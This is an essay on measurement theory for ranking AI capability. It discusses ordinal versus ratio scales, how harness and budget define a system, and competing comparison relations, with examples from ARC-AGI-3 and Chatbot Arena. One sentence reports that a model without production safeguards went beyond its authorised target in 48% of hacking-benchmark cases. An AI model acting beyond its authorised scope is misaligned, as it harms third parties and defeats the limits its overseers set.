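# Comparing AI capability with an order relation and representing the order by real numbers

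## Measurement as a map from comparisons to numbers

The representational theory of measurement studies when, and in what sense, numbers can represent the results of comparisons. It is part of measurement theory, which Luce and Suppes (1974) describe in *Theory of Measurement* as the study of the practice of associating numbers with objects and empirical phenomena. Psychologists, philosophers and mathematicians developed the representational theory for attributes such as length, loudness and preference, but it is not specific to those attributes. In AI evaluation, the comparisons are evaluators' reports that one system is at least as capable as another, and the numbers are the capability scores that an institute publishes for each system. The theory gives conditions under which the scores reproduce the comparisons.

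Mineral hardness is a convenient first example. Mineralogists find which of two stones is harder by drawing a corner of one across the face of the other and looking for a groove. Diamond scratches quartz, quartz scratches calcite, and calcite scratches talc, never the reverse. In the idealised version of the test, two pieces of quartz leave each other unmarked. On Mohs's hardness scale, talc has the number 1, calcite 3, quartz 7 and diamond 10. Anyone who knows these numbers can work out the result of any test, because the stone with the larger number scratches the stone with the smaller one, and stones with equal numbers leave each other unmarked.

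The numbers convey only the order. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, give Mohs's scale as an example of one that is arbitrary except for order. The numbers in either of the last two columns below would represent that order as well as Mohs's do.

| Specimen | Mohs number | Its square | A third assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talc | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Calcite | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Quartz, piece A | 7 | 49 | 6 |
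| Quartz, piece B | 7 | 49 | 6 |
| Diamond | 10 | 100 | 400 |

With Mohs's numbers, the step from calcite to quartz is larger than the step from quartz to diamond (4 against 3). With the squares it is smaller (40 against 51), and in the last column it is far smaller (1 against 394). Scratch tests can't show which column has the right gaps, because all three predict the same scratches.

### Relations and relational systems

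A binary relation on a set either holds or fails to hold for each ordered pair of members. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, suggest thinking of a relation as a complete set of "yes" or "no" answers to one question. The five specimens form 25 ordered pairs, including each stone paired with itself, and the answer to "does x scratch y?" is "yes" for 9 pairs and "no" for 16.

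A relation that allows ties is usually easier to work with. We write x ⪰ y for "x is at least as hard as y" and define it to hold when y does not scratch x. If x ⪰ y holds and y ⪰ x does not, x is strictly harder, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the stones are equally hard, written x ∼ y. Some relations also have pairs for which neither holds, and these pairs are incomparable.

The theory depends on a few properties that a relation may or may not have:

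- A relation is *reflexive* if every object bears it to itself. "At least as hard as" is reflexive; "scratches" is not.
- It is *complete* if, for any two objects x and y, at least one of x ⪰ y and y ⪰ x holds. Hardness passes as long as no two stones scratch each other. (Taking x and y to be the same object shows that a complete relation is also reflexive.)
- It is *transitive* if x ⪰ y and y ⪰ z together imply x ⪰ z. Diamond is at least as hard as quartz, quartz is at least as hard as calcite, and diamond turns out to be at least as hard as calcite.

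That last fact is an empirical finding about stones. Logic does not guarantee it, since the corresponding inference fails for "beats" in rock, paper, scissors.

A relation that is complete and transitive is a *weak order*. A *preorder* need only be reflexive and transitive, so every weak order is a preorder but some preorders are not weak orders. Suppose a collector ranks one stone at least as high as another exactly when it is at least as hard and at least as heavy. This relation is reflexive and transitive, but it is not complete. A one-gram diamond and a fifty-gram lump of quartz are incomparable, because the diamond is harder and the quartz is heavier.

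Incomparable stones are not tied. The quartz lump is incomparable with both the one-gram diamond and a two-gram diamond, yet the two-gram diamond is above the one-gram diamond. By contrast, if x ties with y and y ties with z in a preorder, then x ties with z. Ties therefore sort the objects into *equivalence classes*, each containing everything that ties with a given object. The five specimens in the table fall into four classes by hardness, with the two pieces of quartz sharing one. Scott and Suppes describe the members of a class as perfect substitutes for each other with respect to the relation, so giving them the same number loses no information about it.

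A *relational system* is a set with one or more relations on it. In an *empirical relational system*, the members are identifiable things (Suppes and Zinnes mention weights, persons, attitude statements and sounds) and observation establishes the relations. In a *numerical relational system*, the members are real numbers and the relation is normally a familiar one such as ≥. A *homomorphism* is a function from the empirical system to the numerical one that carries the relations of the first into those of the second. Mohs's assignment is a homomorphism from the stones with "at least as hard as" to the real numbers with ≥. It would also be an *isomorphism* if it gave different numbers to different stones, but measurement shouldn't require this, since two objects can have the same hardness or weight.

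Scott and Suppes define a homomorphism with an "if and only if", so the order of the stones can be recovered from the numbers. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, calls this two-way version a "strong homomorphism" and uses "homomorphism" for a function that preserves the relation in one direction. A function φ is *faithful* if x ⪰ y if and only if φ(x) ≥ φ(y).

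### Existence and uniqueness

Suppes and Zinnes organise the subject around two problems, one of which is whether a suitable function exists. A *representation theorem* is a proof that it does if the empirical relation satisfies certain conditions.

The word "suitable" matters because a representation theorem is interesting when it uses numerical relations that people already know how to calculate with. Suppes and Zinnes point out that for a finite set one can always find some numerical system with the same structure, if one is free to invent the relation among the numbers. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, we can assign 1 to rock, 2 to paper and 3 to scissors, and define a relation that holds only of 2 and 1, of 3 and 2, and of 1 and 3. "Beats" maps onto this relation perfectly, but we learn nothing from it, because the invented relation is just the game written in numerals. If we instead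 fix the ordinary relation > beforehand, no assignment works. Paper needs a larger number than rock, scissors a larger number than paper, and rock a larger number than scissors, so rock would need a number larger than itself.

A binary relation on a finite set has a faithful φ into the real numbers with ≥ exactly when it is a weak order. Scott and Suppes trace the corresponding result for strict rankings of countable sets, finite or infinite, to Cantor. The collector's preorder of stones by hardness and weight has no faithful φ, because any two real numbers are comparable and some pairs of stones are not.

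The other problem is how far the observations fix the numbers. Suppes and Zinnes illustrate it with the weight of the novelist Stendhal. The statement that he weighed 150 on a certain day has no clear meaning without a unit, but the ratio of his weight to Jane Austen's is the same in pounds and in kilograms. A *uniqueness theorem* identifies which changes to φ leave it a homomorphism into the same numerical system. For the scratch test, any change that preserves the order is allowed.

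Length is much more tightly fixed, because rods allow a second kind of observation. One can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, and one can also lay them end to end and compare the result with a third. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, set out the case. Write a ∘ b for rod a and rod b laid end to end. The numbers now have to satisfy two requirements:

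a ≻ b if and only if φ(a) > φ(b), and φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

Squaring the numbers preserved the order of the stones by hardness, but it does not preserve how lengths add. If rods of length 1 and 2 together match a rod of length 3, the squares would require 1 + 4 to equal 9. The only change that preserves both the order and the sums is multiplication by a positive constant, which is a change of unit. The class of allowed changes is the *scale type*, ordinal for hardness and ratio for length. It depends on which relations someone has observed among the objects, so the numerals alone do not reveal it.

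### How the theory developed

The theory began with length and similar properties. Suppes and Zinnes credit Hölder's *The axioms of quantity and the theory of measurement* (1901) with a complete and rigorous set of axioms for properties that add as lengths do. Ferrante and colleagues credit Hölder with the first proof that two additive assignments of numbers to lengths can differ only by a positive constant factor.

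This was of little help to psychologists. The physicist Norman Campbell held in 1920 that fundamental measurement, the kind that rests on no earlier measurement, requires an empirical operation resembling addition. Suppes and Zinnes, reporting his view four decades later, remarked that psychology still had almost no such operations. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement more broadly, as any assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. The scratch test qualifies under this definition. Stevens also classified scales by the transformations that leave them intact, but his classification was informal, and researchers still needed a way to show which type of scale their observations supported.

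Scott and Suppes supplied the missing framework in 1958, using the logician Alfred Tarski's theory of models. They treated a body of data as a relational system, and a theory of measurement as a class of such systems that all map into one fixed numerical system. They acknowledged that the classical axioms for mass yield exactly the desired numbers but require an infinite set of objects, which no laboratory has, while for relations that people can observe, there is often no compact set of conditions that would guarantee those numbers. This difficulty remains. They set aside data collection and started their analysis from the yes-or-no answers.

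Suppes and Zinnes surveyed the approach, with many worked cases from psychology. In 1971 Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky published the first of the three volumes of *Foundations of Measurement*, which later writers treat as the landmark work. In a passage that Ferrante and colleagues quote, the four describe measurement as constructing homomorphisms from empirical structures of interest into useful numerical structures.

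*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) has since applied the theory to information retrieval (IR), the field concerned with search engines. Averaging scores assumes that their possible values are evenly spaced, and the paper argues that this is false for most of the popular scores for search results. It replaces each score with its rank among the possible values. On average across the experiments, this changed about a quarter of the verdicts on which search systems differ significantly. Moffat objected that the original scores are more meaningful, provided they reflect how useful the results are to some identified group of users. The dispute is about the gaps between numbers and what may be done with them, an issue on which Stevens's classification has always been contentious.

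Rizza's recent paper responds to critics who, in his view, have read too much into the theory. On his account, the theory shows which scales follow from a modeller's assumptions, and the modeller remains free to drop those assumptions. It does not provide a uniform foundation for measurement in every science or limit which scales scientists may use. The field also extends beyond single homomorphisms, and even beyond numbers. Rizza describes work by Niederée that assigns each object a set of logical formulae as its value. Rizza agrees with Heilmann, another of the critics, that calibration and error lie outside the theory's mathematical core, though they matter a great deal to experimenters.

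Tal objected that the theory rests on an unrealistic picture in which scientists first extract a non-numerical structure from raw data and only then assign numbers. Rizza concedes that physicists mostly do not work this way but denies that the theory requires it. He points to a model of experiments in which people assign numbers to sounds. The theorist then uses those numbers to define a relation among the sounds. Rizza does not discuss AI, but evaluators of AI systems are usually in the same position as this theorist. They start with success rates or points, and if they want a relation of the form "at least as capable as", they have to define it from those numbers.

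Rizza is defending the field, but he grants that its founders invited the stricter reading by habitually calling their work foundational. Capability scores need only the conditional claim that if the comparisons have certain properties, then numbers of a certain kind exist and are fixed to a certain degree. Whether the comparisons have those properties has to be tested.

### A proposal for AI systems

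Perrier (2025) proposes applying this apparatus to AI in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, an extended abstract dated July 2025. Perrier argues that evaluation research consists largely of practices whose results cannot be compared. The proposal starts with the ingredients described above: a set 𝒮 of AI systems, a relation ⪰ read as "is at least as capable as", and a function from 𝒮 to the real numbers that should preserve the relation. Perrier writes the relation and the function as ⪰_T and φ_T, where the subscript T denotes the tasks. One system can therefore rank above another on a set of programming tasks and below it on a set of translation tasks without contradiction.

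The most practical suggestion is that every claim to have measured something should state four items: the empirical system, the numerical system, the function between them, and the group of transformations that leave the function's empirical content unchanged. For the scratch test, these are the stones with the relation "at least as hard as", the real numbers with ≥, Mohs's assignment of numbers to stones, and the strictly increasing functions. Someone publishing a capability score would have to state the same four items, and the empirical system and the group of transformations would probably take the most thought.

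Order is only one part of the programme. Perrier wants to combine the representational theory with measure theory (the mathematics underlying probability) and with the practical traditions of metrology and psychometrics. Perrier also sketches five layers at which one might measure an AI system, from its chips up to its social setting. To account for noise, Perrier treats the performance of system s on tasks T as a random variable and compares distributions. Perrier doubts that axioms alone will achieve much with systems this complex and expects to rely heavily on statistical models.

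Perrier's proposal is so far only a plan. Perrier calls the formulas "preliminary mathematical sketches", proves no representation theorem for AI systems, reports no data on any system, and leaves the fuller treatment to later work. The hardest questions remain open, including whether the ordering breaks down when one system surpasses another on some tasks but not on others. Perrier also writes that if the relation proves transitive and consistent across repeated tests, one might prove that "an interval or ordinal scale exists". That is too generous because, as in the example of the stones, comparisons of order support only an ordinal scale. An interval scale, on which differences are meaningful, would need evidence about differences.

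The missing theorem matters little for a finite list of AI systems, since the old result about weak orders applies to any finite set. The larger gap is empirical, because nobody can check whether ⪰_T is complete and transitive before settling which test establishes the relation and what exactly the members of 𝒮 are. Perrier takes the set as given, but lists among the obstacles that an AI system may keep changing as it learns or as its developers fine-tune it.

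## Deciding what counts as one AI system

A representation function φ gives each member of a set S exactly one number, so an evaluator has to decide what the members are before looking for φ. A model name is not enough to identify a member, because the same model can get different scores on the same test. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on one set of puzzle games, 62.7% and 99.9%. If "GPT-6 Astra" were a single member of S, φ would need two values for it.

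The members of S should therefore be *AI systems*, where a system is a model together with everything the evaluator holds fixed while testing it. This includes the model's exact version and date, the harness (the software that gives the model its task, tools and memory, and collects its answers), the tools, the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of attempts, the budget and the safeguards. Changing any of these produces a different member of S, though its score may be the same.

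In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary of the system elsewhere. They treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which one measures by holding the object fixed and varying its circumstances. They count the available tools and the time for deliberation among the circumstances. Both ways of drawing the boundary work, as long as every variable is assigned either to the system or to its circumstances.

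### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the model needs for each level, compared with how many were needed by people ARC Prize recruited.

The two harnesses present the same games but differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. ARC Prize ran Astra in each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for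 how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

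These are twelve members of S. The lowest score with the adapter is 34 points above the highest score without it, and the most expensive adapter run cost less than the cheapest Standard run. The effort labels are a poor guide to cost, since the Standard run with no reasoning was the most expensive of all. It also scored about twice as high as the Standard run at low effort.

OpenAI had described a likely mechanism in July, using its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again at every move. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth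 as many output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but the effect is not limited to its models' settings. In *Continual Harness*, Karten ran one model in two other harnesses on the public games and got 20.54% for $774 in one and 8.25% for $5,674 in the other.

Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other scores from the Standard harness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol. Since the interface was the same, the gaps reflect the models and their effort settings. Comparing the 99.9% with Astra's 54.8% at the same effort level isolates the effect of the harness. The 99.9% can also be compared with the score of another company's model running with that company's own memory features on the same games, but that comparison ranks packages of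 model and software.

Comparing 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is misleading because both the model and the harness differ. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this comparison spread widely and that TNW itself had published it. It would be a similar mistake to rank Sol above Opus 5 because OpenAI's July figure for Sol was 38.3% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Sol had a different harness and played the public games, whereas ARC Prize's official scores come from games it keeps hidden. Opus 5's score can also change with the harness, and TNW mentions an Nvidia harness in which it cleared every level. We therefore can't say whether Opus 5 is more capable than Sol without specifying the harness each one uses.

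Some harnesses also contain part of the solution. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's older model Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness to score 97.1% on one known ARC-AGI-3 game. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He concedes in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

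### The other things to fix

One model name can refer to several sets of weights. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The entry was an experimental version, and the site's operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The high rank puzzled users of the public version. The operator then added the public version as a separate entry, which was the right fix because the two versions are different members of S.

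If the definition of a system doesn't specify its tools, it doesn't distinguish a model that solves a maze directly from one that writes a program to solve it. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could execute code. In one maze game, Astra wrote a route-finding program and added modules for combat and for moving guards. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of model and tools, and its policy is to test with code execution and web search off by default.

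Prompts and sampling settings do their damage less visibly. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write the observed score on question i as

θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ.

Here θᵢ is the capability the evaluator wants to measure, xᵢ is the wording of the question, h stands for sampling settings such as temperature (which controls how random the choice of each token is), c is the surrounding context, including the system prompt, and εᵢ is random error. Repeating the test averages out εᵢ but leaves the other shifts in place. If two models run with different settings h and h′, the difference between their scores includes r(h) − r(h′) however often the evaluator repeats the test. A setting can also produce a system that no customer can run. At one point, OpenAI's launch post for Astra raised Sol's score on a hacking benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%, and TNW reports that the higher figure came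 from a reasoning level that is not commercially available for Sol.

The number of attempts a system gets can affect its measured success more than any other factor. Suppose a system succeeds at a task in 20% of independent attempts. If the evaluator counts the task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the chance of a solution is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A system that gets only one attempt would need an 89% success rate per attempt to match that.

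Safeguards matter most on tasks that a guarded model may refuse. Google plans to give trusted defenders a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. The name "Gemini 4 Argon" would then refer to two systems, which could rank very differently on a set of hacking tasks. Developers do not always make clear whether a model was tested with safeguards. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reports that Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and that Astra did so in 0%, but it is unclear from the sentence whether Astra had safeguards.

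### Budgets and crossing cost curves

Because a budget can vary, one model in one harness yields a family of systems, one for each budget an evaluator might allow. Let f(b) be the best score the model reaches at a cost of at most b. This function never falls as b rises, because any score reachable within a smaller budget is also reachable within a larger one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost and connects the points for one model at different reasoning levels.

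Two such curves can cross. The figures below are invented.

| Budget per task | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
| $10 | 55% | 50% |
| $100 | 60% | 75% |

P is ahead up to $10 and Q is ahead at $100. In *LLM Capability Limits*, Liu (2026) proves that an upgrade can produce this kind of reversal, and gives a minimal example in which the task is to say whether two random bits differ. The old system sees only the first bit, so it can't be right more than half the time. The new system sees both bits and could, given enough computation, always be right. But suppose that, within a shared budget, the old system can answer "same" every time and the new one can run only a rule that is always wrong. The new system is then worse at this budget, though it is better without a limit. The example is artificial and isn't evidence of how often real models behave this way. Astra's two harnesses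 don't show such a reversal, since the adapter does better than Standard at every budget for which ARC Prize has a Standard result.

One remedy is to compare models at a stated budget b, so that x ⪰ y holds if and only if f_x(b) ≥ f_y(b). Any two models are then comparable, but the order holds only for that b. A stricter remedy requires f_x(b) ≥ f_y(b) at every budget in a stated range. P and Q are then incomparable, so no faithful φ exists for a set that contains both. The first remedy suits a buyer who knows their budget. The question of whether Q is more capable than P in general probably has no yes-or-no answer.

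A budget in money needs a date because prices change. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Argon matches Astra on a composite index at 60% of the cost per task, but this is at introductory prices, and the same computation will cost more when the discount ends. A budget in tokens avoids this problem but is subject to product limits, which are 1 million output tokens for Argon and 128,000 for Astra. The budget must also be enforced. ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, but all twelve Astra runs exceeded it.

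### Selection among private variants

Even a complete description of a system can mislead if the developer chose that system from many others by comparing their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test several variants on Chatbot Arena before a release and retract the scores they disliked. In the most extreme case, it counted 27 private variants from one provider. A press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, identifies the provider as Meta, in the month before Llama 4's release.

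The size of the resulting bias is in dispute. A simulation in the paper showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 20 variants. LMArena, which operates the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the plot's numbers have nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in the same dispute, explains that the simulation takes the highest of several draws from a bell curve, so the result depends on the assumed spread. In the note's own simulation of up to 50 identical submissions, which used the site's statistical model, the differences were negligible.

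The arithmetic partly supports the objection. If 20 equally good variants have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest score exceeds the true value by about 1.87σ on average. A gain of 100 points needs a σ of about 54 points, and a σ of 5 gives a gain of only about 9. But companies don't submit 27 identical models. When variants really differ, the winner may be better at pleasing these voters, and its score may be accurate for that one system. It is a mistake to treat that score as typical of the developer's models or as a sign of strength on other tasks.

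LMArena also corrected the paper's figure for the share of open models on the leaderboard from 8.8% to 40.9%, saying that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama. On selection, LMArena replied that it publishes only the score of the model that the company releases. Willison found this disappointing, since a company can still test dozens of variants and release the one that scored highest. The policy ensures that the published entry is a real member of S, but readers can't tell how the company picked it without knowing the number of variants and the rule for choosing. A fresh set of votes on the chosen variant would remove the part of its lead that was luck.

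### Finite, countable and uncountable sets

The systems an evaluator has tested form a finite set, such as the twelve Astra runs. The evaluator should publish the whole list, because adding a system can change the order of the others under some ways of combining results.

Many claims about capability cover systems outside the list. "This model cannot solve these games" covers every harness, prompt and budget that anyone could combine with the model, and Sol's 7.8% was weak evidence for such a broad claim. The set of all systems that digital hardware could run is infinite but *countable*, meaning that one can arrange its members in a sequence. A computer stores the weights, harness code, prompt and settings as a finite string of bits. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so one can list the strings of length 1, then those of length 2, and so on. Every system then appears at some finite position.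 A system with live web access fits in this sequence only if the evaluator also fixes a copy of the web. A cap on memory makes the set finite but still enormous, since a trillion 16-bit weights alone allow 2 to the power of 16 trillion combinations.

Theorists often let a model's parameters be real numbers, with infinitely many digits. One such parameter is enough to make S *uncountable*, meaning that no list can contain all its members. Given any list of numbers between 0 and 1, we can construct a number that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it is missing from the list. No machine stores such parameters, but the idealisation matters because a weak order guarantees a faithful φ on every finite or countable set, though not on every uncountable one.

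### A specification template

Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which researchers document the modelling decisions behind a test. The template below only identifies one member of S, in this case the Astra run that scored 62.7%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task set T | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private games, scored by action efficiency |
| Model version and date | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Harness | ARC Prize's Standard harness |
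| Tools | None beyond the moves of each game |
| Prompt | ARC Prize's system prompt, identical for all models |
| Sampling settings | Reasoning effort "max"; no temperature in ARC Prize's post |
| Attempts | One run, no averaging |
| Budget | $26,098 spent, at retail prices; above the policy's $10,000 cap |
| Safeguards | No information in ARC Prize's post |
| Selection | Highest of six effort levels in this harness, all six public |
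| Set S | Finite: the systems with official Standard-harness scores |

The missing entry for safeguards probably matters little for puzzle games, but it would make a score on hacking tasks very hard to interpret. To compare Astra with another model, an evaluator would keep every row the same except the model's version and date, and choose the effort level for both by the same rule.

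## Turning "at least as capable as" into a test

The statement x ⪰ y has no definite meaning for two members of a fixed set S until an evaluator says how to find out whether it is true. For stones, the scratch test does this. Comparing AI systems requires a similar test, which could show either that x ⪰ y is true or that it is false.

Two common practices fail this condition. One is choosing the tasks after seeing the results. A developer whose system leads on some tasks and trails on others can nearly always find a selection on which it leads, so the claim that it leads was never at risk. The other is using a test so easy that every system passes, or so hard that every system fails. Either way, all the systems tie, whatever their differences. Tasks that are too easy are a problem for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on software tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that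 its suite contains relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do.

A complete procedure specifies which tasks the systems attempt and how many times, how to score each attempt, and how to decide from the scores whether one system is at least as capable as another. There are more ways to do the last step than one might expect.

### Four invented systems and six relations

Suppose S contains four systems and the task set T has three categories: code, mathematics, and questions about long documents. The invented figures below give the percentage of tasks that each system solves, and for now we treat them as exact.

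| System | Code | Mathematics | Long documents | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 40 | 63.3 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 80 | 60.0 |
| C | 40 | 80 | 50 | 56.7 |
| D | 30 | 35 | 35 | 33.3 |

Each of the following conditions is a possible meaning of x ⪰ y on T:

1. The mean score of x is at least as high as that of y.
2. In every category, x scores at least as high as y.
3. The number of categories in which x leads y is at least the number in which y leads x.
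4. Judges who compare answers from both systems prefer x at least as often as y.
5. The hardest level at which x reaches a stated success rate is at least as hard as the hardest such level for y.
6. The scores of x stochastically dominate those of y: for every score t, x is at least as likely as y to score t or more.

The success rates are enough to apply the first three.

| Pair | (1) Higher mean | (2) At least as good in every category | (3) Ahead in more categories |
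|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | Neither | A, 2 to 1 |
| B and C | B | Neither | B, 2 to 1 |
| A and C | A | Neither | C, 2 to 1 |
| D and any other | The other | The other | The other, 3 to 0 |

All three relations rank D last, but they disagree about A and C. A has the higher mean, while C scores higher in mathematics and long documents. Relation (2) leaves A, B and C incomparable with one another, and relation (3) puts them in a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

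The three relations suit different purposes, so none of these verdicts is a mistake. The mean suits a buyer who will send the system equal amounts of each kind of work and cares only about how many jobs it completes. A buyer who doesn't know the mix of work can rely only on relation (2), which guarantees that x does at least as well as y whatever the mix. Counting categories makes sense when the scores have no common unit, such as a percentage and a number of points in a game, because it uses only which system is ahead in each category, not by how much.

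### Judges, difficulty levels and distributions

The success rates of A and B don't determine which one judges would prefer, so relation (4) needs its own sample of requests, a group of judges and a rule for ties. Chatbot Arena uses a statistical model called Bradley–Terry to turn judges' votes into scores. The relation depends on who the judges are. A panel of programmers, for example, might well have ranked Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick lower than the site's voters did.

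Relation (5) needs tasks sorted by difficulty. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, the AI security company Irregular recommends running each test several times, calculating the success rate at each difficulty level and plotting the rates as a curve, which normally starts near 100% and falls towards zero. The capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a threshold chosen in advance, such as 10%. Irregular grants that this loses information but thinks that decision-makers often need one number.

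The best-known case of relation (5) is METR's 50% time horizon. Kwa, Bloom and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as a way to express the abilities of AI systems in human terms. They timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks and used those times to measure difficulty. An AI system's horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for a success rate of 80%.

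Which system ranks higher can depend on the threshold. Suppose the mathematics tasks in T are divided equally among five levels. In the rates below, A averages 60% and B averages 40%, as in the first table.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

At a 50% threshold, A reaches level 3 and B reaches level 2. At a 20% threshold, A reaches level 4 and B reaches level 5, which reverses the order. A low threshold suits someone worried about hackers, since an attacker can often try again after a failure. Someone who wants to leave a system unsupervised will set a high threshold.

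Perrier suggests stochastic dominance, relation (6), for comparing systems whose scores vary from run to run. Suppose one system scores 50 on every run, and another scores 0 on half its runs and 100 on the rest. The first is more likely to score at least 50, but the second is more likely to score 100, so neither dominates the other, although their means are equal.

The result also depends on which distribution the evaluator looks at. Suppose we pick one of the three categories at random and let the score be the system's success rate in it. In ascending order, the possible scores are 40, 60 and 90 for A; 40, 60 and 80 for B; 40, 50 and 80 for C; and 30, 35 and 35 for D. At each position, A's score is at least as high as B's, B's is at least as high as C's, and C's is higher than D's. Relation (6) therefore ranks the systems A, B, C, D, though relation (2) could not compare the top three, because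 relation (6) ignores which category each score came from. It matches A's 90 in code against B's 80 in long documents and ranks A higher, even though B is better than A for someone who needs a system for long documents.

With this choice of distribution, a system that is at least as good as another in every category also dominates it, and a system that dominates another has at least as high a mean. Relation (2) is therefore the most demanding of the three, and comparing means is the least demanding.

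### What each definition guarantees

Some properties of a relation follow from its definition, and no data could upset them. Others depend on the systems.

| Relation | Guaranteed by the definition | Open to testing |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Higher mean | Complete and transitive | Whether the order holds on new tasks |
| (2) At least as good in every category | Reflexive and transitive | Whether it is complete |
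| (3) Ahead in more categories | Complete | Whether it is transitive |
| (4) Preferred by judges | Complete, if judges see every pair and a tie counts as half a vote for each | Whether it is transitive, and whether other judges agree |
| (5) Reaches a success rate at greater difficulty | Complete and transitive | Whether success falls as difficulty rises, and whether other thresholds give the same order |
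| (6) Stochastic dominance | Reflexive and transitive | Whether it is complete |

Relations (1) and (5) are weak orders because each gives every system one number (a mean or a level) and compares the numbers. Relation (2) is transitive because ≥ is transitive within each category. Relations (3) and (4) are not guaranteed to be transitive, because the categories or judges that put x over y may differ from those that put y over z.

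It is easy to define a relation that is guaranteed to be complete, transitive and representable by real numbers, so evaluators shouldn't prefer a relation just because its definition guarantees these properties. For any function s that assigns a real number to each system, we can define x ⪰ y to mean s(x) ≥ s(y). This relation is complete and transitive because ≥ is complete and transitive on the real numbers, and s represents it by definition. For example, s could be the number of letters in a system's name. Claude Opus 5 then has 10, GPT-6 Astra has 8 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 6, and these numbers represent the resulting order even though they don't measure capability.

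The mean score is in the same position as long as it defines the relation. If an institute defines "at least as capable" as "has at least as high a mean on our benchmark", its claim that the scores faithfully represent capability is true by definition. Unlike the number of letters, however, the mean might also predict results that weren't used in the definition, and those predictions are the empirical content of the ranking.

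An evaluator can check the order with new tasks of the same kinds. If A led B because A's developer had trained it on the test questions, the lead should shrink on questions that nobody has seen. Tasks of a new kind are a harder check. If the evaluator adds a fourth category, B overtakes A on the mean if it leads A there by more than 10 points, while D would need a lead of more than 70 points to overtake C. The claim that C is above D is therefore much safer than the claim that A is above B, though both hold by definition on the original T.

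A third check compares the order with one from a different procedure, such as a difficulty threshold or a panel of judges. If the two orders agree, there is some reason to think that the results of both procedures depend on a common property of the systems. If the orders differ, the evaluator should report the relation as what was measured ("higher mean on T") and not as "capability".

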